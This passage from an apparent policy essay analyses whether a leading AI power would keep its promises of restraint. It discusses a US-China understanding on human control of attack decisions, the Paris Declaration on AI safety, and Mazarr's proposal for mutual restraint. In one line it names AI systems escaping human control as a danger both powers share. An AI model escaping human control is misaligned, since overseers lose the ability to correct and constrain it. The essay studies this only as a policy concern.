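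Even if Bessent's version is complete, it does little to restrain a state that wants to exploit its lead. The promise limits only what machines may decide, so a president could order an attack with AI-designed weapons and still satisfy the requirement that a human be involved. The promise is probably easy to keep for now, because few governments want software to start a war. Keeping it could become hard in a fast conflict, when waiting for an officer's approval might mean losing, but the word "major" is vague enough that each side could largely decide for itself when the rule applies.

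China can still punish the United States for breaking the agreement, since it has nuclear weapons and a large AI industry. But American policy aims to widen the US lead in AI. In the week of the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, and Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. He insisted that the competition would not affect the agreement. The power-shift problem is a reason to doubt this, because the further China falls behind, the less the United States loses by breaking its word.

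Chinese commentators have the opposite worry, that a promise could help keep China behind. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned before the September summit that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise.

American law provides little support for such promises. An understanding announced on television is not a treaty, and no court could enforce it. Congress could most obviously restrain a president over the decision to use force, but Patell and Guest explain how weak that restraint has become. Government lawyers argued that the 2011 air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" under the law that limits wars without congressional approval to 60 days. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation before a significant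 armed conflict, which it defined as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An attack using AI might involve no soldiers in combat and end in a day. In some circumstances, a president can limit advance notice of covert action to eight congressional leaders, so most of Congress might learn of an operation only after it had succeeded.

The understanding also covers only two countries. It does not protect India, Brazil or Denmark, whose governments had no say in it. China and the United States share some dangers, such as terrorists using AI or systems that escape human control, and these may keep the two governments talking. In September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*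 (2026) also reported plans for a regular dialogue. A shared fear of accidents gives both countries a reason to exchange warnings, but it does not give the stronger one a reason to leave the weaker one alone.

### The Paris Call

Ten days before the Shenzhen meeting, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of a broader declaration. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries: France, Britain, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland, Bahrain and Sierra Leone. Early reports named six, possibly because the list remains open, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies that signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that Bessent took part in the discussions but that the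 United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

The signatories promised common methods for evaluating advanced models and better sharing of information about serious incidents. Developers also promised to build ways to shut down their systems, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc notes, so a breach is hard to identify.

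In Ikenberry's theory, the leader accepts rules so that weaker states will accept them too. In Paris several weaker states accepted commitments while the two strongest AI powers stayed out. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports Trump's warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, which might explain why Washington would prefer to stay out. The American companies' signatures do not replace a commitment by Washington, because a company's promise to test its models does not limit what the Pentagon does with them. Rivals may not see much difference between the companies and the American state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

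The Paris Call addresses dangerous technology, not domination by one state, so it would be unfair to dismiss it for failing to prevent domination. Reports of serious incidents could help weaker governments judge how capable the leading systems are. But a government that fears an AI leader's intentions can learn little about them from a declaration the leader did not sign.

### The case for mutual restraint

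Mazarr is more hopeful in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He was responding to a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers should deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close. Mazarr thinks such threats are not credible, because neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also would not know when to strike, since no clear threshold separates a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

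Mazarr recommends that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that Washington show restraint in using new capabilities so that others do not expect it to subjugate them. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. The promises would be a basis for further measures, while each country protected its infrastructure, kept up in AI and preserved its ability to retaliate. In the promise-keeping condition, he wants to keep c high, so that a country always loses a lot by breaking a promise.

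Much depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. Scientists still have to test discoveries and factories still have to make things, so even a large lead in software may take years to become military power. If he is right, rivals will have time to respond. AI that greatly sped up experiments and manufacturing would weaken his argument, but rapid progress in programming or mathematics alone would not prove him wrong.

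Patell and Guest also doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is attainable, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level. Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear warheads and the leader can stop each one with 99 per cent reliability. On average, three would still get through. If the failures are independent, the chance of stopping all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A leader facing those odds has a strong reason to keep its promise to that rival, whatever its intentions, but countries without nuclear weapons would not have this protection.

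### Where the comparison with 1945 misleads

The postwar record could make an AI leader look more trustworthy than it is. In 1945 the United States needed Europe's markets, bases and soldiers, and it could not keep its allies' willing help for long by threatening them. AI that did much of the work of employees, engineers and troops would reduce that need, so the leader would have less reason to accept limits in return for cooperation. Ikenberry thinks a wide gap in power makes such a bargain easier, but in this case the gap might mean the leader doesn't need one.

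American promises after the war were also easier to check than an AI leader's would be. Allies could count troops and read tariff schedules. Patell and Guest point out that it would be very hard for outsiders to confirm what a leading AI system could do, and even harder to confirm that no secret system existed. Outsiders might have to monitor large amounts of computing power inside the leader's territory, which few governments would welcome.

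The same history could also make an AI leader look more dangerous than it is. Unlike Guatemala in 1954, China today can do a great deal to the United States. Some smaller countries also have leverage, because makers of advanced AI chips depend heavily on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. Even the American atomic monopoly, which Washington protected by refusing to share nuclear secrets with Britain under the McMahon Act, lasted only four years and gave Washington little control over Moscow.

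An AI leader might also gain less from domination than its rivals fear. If AI makes a country much richer through new industries and medicines, conquest may add little to what it could gain peacefully, and B may not rise as much as the power-shift problem assumes. If the leader expects rivals to catch up, it also has a motive to accept rules that will protect it later, which Ikenberry compares to insurance. That motive would be weaker the more the leader believed it could make its advantage permanent.
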